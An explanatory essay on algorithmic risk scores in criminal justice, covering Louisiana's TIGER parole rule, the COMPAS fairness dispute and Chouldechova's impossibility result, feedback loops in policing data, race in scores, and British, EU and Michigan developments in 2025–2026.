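The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. He argued that the delinquent will either reoffend or not, for his own reasons. This is a weak argument against statistics, because, as the epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out, a doctor who treats every patient as unique has no use for experience either. But Allport's objection is stronger when the forecast decides how long a person stays in prison, because people generally expect a sentence to depend on what the prisoner did.

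Louisiana has gone further than other American states in judging people by such predictions. Under a 2024 law, most people already in its prisons can ask for parole only if a program called TIGER rates them low-risk. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, the prison wrote to him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, so he was no longer eligible. Most of what the program counts, including age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, was fixed long ago, and nothing a prisoner does to reform himself can improve the score.

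Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history, went before the board in 2021, when he was still eligible for a hearing. The warden spoke for him and the board released him. Almost four years later he was sober and working as a truck driver. His success does not prove the score wrong, because even when 40 of 100 people in a group reoffend, 60 do not. The law denies all 100 a hearing, where a board might try to judge which of them would reoffend.

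Meehl's reply applies here too, because the board may be bad at telling prisoners apart. But if the problem is that the score ignores conduct in prison, its designers could add it. In the British study, violence in custody, especially against staff, was by far the most precise indicator of later serious violence among men. Counting such conduct would give prisoners some control over their scores, though they would still be judged partly on other people's records. How much that matters depends partly on what parole is. To someone who sees early release as a favour that the state may ration, the odds of reoffending are a reasonable basis for doing so. But the law professor Sonja Starr told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. If so, Louisiana has made old sentences harsher because of a forecast.

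TIGER's designers built it to decide which prisoners needed counselling, therapy or job training. In an article from LSU, the university that helped to develop it, a corrections official praised it for showing field officers whom to spend time with. When TIGER is used this way, a mistakenly high score leads the state to provide an unnecessary class, but under the new law the same mistake can keep someone in prison years longer.

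Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) that forecasting who will fail does not show what would help. In a passage that Recht quotes, they write that treating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial as a prediction problem does not "help us discover better interventions".

### Forecasts that produce their own evidence

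Crime records depend partly on where the police looked. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt built much of *Against Prediction* (2007) on this fact. If the police concentrate on a group because it has more convictions, they will find more of its crimes, its share of convictions will grow, and the next forecast will seem to justify even more attention.

This can happen even when behaviour does not differ. In an invented example, two districts each have 100 drug users. The police make twice as many stops in the first and catch 20 users there and 10 in the second. A program trained on those arrests recommends the same division of stops, and the next year's figures confirm it. If the police instead make 80 percent of their stops in the first district, they catch 24 users there and 6 in the second. The forecast then looks even more accurate, although drug use has not changed.

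Harcourt added that such profiling can increase crime. If the people the police target have few other ways to earn a living, extra policing may deter them very little, while everyone else may commit more crime because the police are watching them less. Whether total crime rises depends on how strongly each group responds to the change in policing, which crime records alone do not show.

The same loop could occur in prisons. Britain's Ministry of Justice promotes a program that predicts violence from factors such as a prisoner's age and earlier incidents in custody, so that staff can supervise dangerous prisoners more closely. Closer supervision may prevent fights, but it may also lead officers to record incidents they would otherwise have missed, which would raise the prisoner's next score.

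Acting on a forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Setchi and colleagues note that the people whom probation officers consider riskiest already receive more supervision and support. If this keeps some of them from reoffending, the program will appear to have been wrong about them. Once a score is in use, it is therefore hard to judge its accuracy from reoffending figures alone.

ProPublica later reported that 40.3 percent of people released in Louisiana at the end of their sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2 percent of those released on parole. The parole board had presumably chosen people who were less likely to reoffend, so the gap does not measure the effect of parole itself. But if parole reduces reoffending at all, refusing it to everyone with a moderate risk score will cause some of the reoffending that the scores predict.

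### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about risk scores began in 2016, when Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. It compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The program had flagged as risky 44.9 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5 percent of the White ones, a measure called the false positive rate. Conversely, it had given low scores to 47.7 percent of the White defendants who reoffended and 28 percent of the Black ones.

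Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test. A judge sees a defendant's score without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend, so a given score ought to indicate the same chance of reoffending for everyone. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, since about six in ten of both the Black and the White people it flagged reoffended.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect program cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' base rates differ. If its flags are equally reliable in both groups, its error rates cannot all be equal too. The proof rests on an identity:

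false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

Here b is the base rate of reoffending, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. If two groups have the same v and s but different b, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with v and s both at 60 percent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
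|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would have stayed out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. The program could flag only 17 percent of such people in that group and keep its flags equally reliable, but it would then catch only about 26 percent of the group's reoffenders instead of 60 percent.

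In Broward County, about 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the White ones reoffended. If 60 percent of the defendants COMPAS flagged in each group had reoffended, and COMPAS had flagged 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for White ones. That difference is roughly three quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders than of the White ones.

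The proof does not establish which standard a court should prefer. Northpointe's suits an official who has to know what a score means, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know his chance of being wrongly flagged. The base rates are also a problem, because "reoffended" in these figures means that the police caught and charged someone. If they watch one group more closely, COMPAS could be equally reliable for both groups at predicting charges but not at predicting crimes. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, argue that designers should settle whether the data measure the right thing before deciding to build a tool.

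### Whether a score should include race

Unlike GRIOT, COMPAS and TIGER do not use a person's race, but they use facts that vary with it. COMPAS includes features of a person's neighbourhood and their parents' criminal history, which Setchi and colleagues say very few such programs do. TIGER counts marijuana convictions. The economist Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and White Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest more Black users because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Counting marijuana convictions brings that difference into the score even though race is left out.

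Leaving race out of a risk score can make it less accurate. In a hypothetical city, the police charge Black men for minor drug possession that they overlook in White men, so a drug conviction is a weaker sign of danger in a Black man. Of every 100 Black men with such a conviction, 20 later commit a violent crime, compared with 40 of every 100 White men. If the two groups are the same size, a program without data on race forecasts a 30 percent risk for every man, which is too high for the Black men and too low for the White men. Adding race corrects both forecasts, although it reduces the average squared error only from 0.21 to 0.20.

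Accuracy can also differ by sex. When Setchi and colleagues trained one model on men and women together, without adjusting for the much larger number of men, it performed worst for women. They ended up with separate models for men and women, and alcohol problems mattered much more in the women's model.

Correcting for race, however, could have the opposite effect. If Black men in the records were charged again more often than White men with the same history, a program that knew their race would raise their scores, even if heavier policing explained the whole difference. Two men with identical pasts would then get different scores because of their colour, which leaving out race was supposed to prevent. It is safer to record race but use it only to check the results.

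The British researchers did this with ethnicity. They report that false positive rates for five ethnic groups were within the margin of error after adjusting for differences in base rates and other variables such as age. This is reassuring about how the model works, but it does not answer ProPublica's complaint. False positive rates diverge mainly because base rates differ, so a comparison that adjusts for base rates leaves out most of what a wrongly flagged person would object to.

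### Law and practice in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes the European Commission's example of a police force that predicts crime from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A force that used GRIOT on suspects would be doing much the same.

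The word "solely" keeps the ban narrow. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that crime prediction outside the ban counts as high-risk, meaning it is legal under certain conditions. A reoffending score that draws on convictions would probably fall into the high-risk category.

Britain is outside the Union, and its government was meanwhile studying how to predict homicides. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the "Homicide Prediction Project" in *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Statewatch objected to the use of data on mental health, addiction and disability, and of police records that it considers racist. In a 2023 reply to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Justice had described the project as research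 that would not affect any individual's case, but Statewatch pointed out that other documents mentioned "future operationalisation".

The ministry published the results in December 2025, in the study by Setchi and colleagues. They followed 274,811 people with criminal convictions for nine years. About 4.5 percent of the men and 1.9 percent of the women were convicted of serious violence in that time, a category that includes homicide but is much wider. Of the people flagged by the best model, roughly one in five men and one in 15 women were later convicted of such an offence. Among flagged women whose records had not been used to train the model, the figure was about one in 22, though there were few of them. Data from two local police forces, which covered less than a tenth of the people, did not significantly improve the predictions.

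Based on the figures for men in the model's development data, it would flag about 370 of every 10,000 men. About 75 of these would commit serious violence and nearly 300 would not, while the model would miss about 375 others who would. Its false positive rate would be only about 3 percent, but four in five flags would be wrong because so few men are violent in this way. Such a flag might be good enough for deciding whom a probation officer should see more often, but it would be a poor reason to keep someone in prison. Setchi and colleagues themselves write that nobody can predict such an offence with high certainty.

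England and Wales already use older scores every day. The Offender Assessment System (OASys) has produced more than seven million scores, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, and prisoners have complained that they cannot get false entries corrected. Being able to inspect the formula is not much help to them if the information entered into it is wrong. Earlier Ministry of Justice research also found the system's predictions less accurate for Black offenders than for White offenders.

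Newer methods have not yet solved these problems. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova et al., 2026) reviewed 40 models from 38 studies and judged their clinical usefulness poor. Only three of the studies had tested a model on outside data, and 31 had a high risk of bias, mostly in the analysis. These results are compatible with Meehl's, since his rules only had to predict better than an expert. A program can do that and still be too unreliable for the decision it is meant to inform.

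In Louisiana the number of people released on parole fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the new rules took effect, though the same package of laws also required the board to be unanimous. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan planned to start a trial in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026, in which a score based on continually updated data would help set each prisoner's security level. The level affects how freely a man can move and whether he can take vocational or college courses.

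Officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately, but they did not explain in their announcement how they arrived at that figure. If it means that the share of correct flags would rise by 30 percent, flags that are now right one time in five would be right about one time in four. The officials also did not say in the announcement which facts the system uses or whether staff can overrule it.
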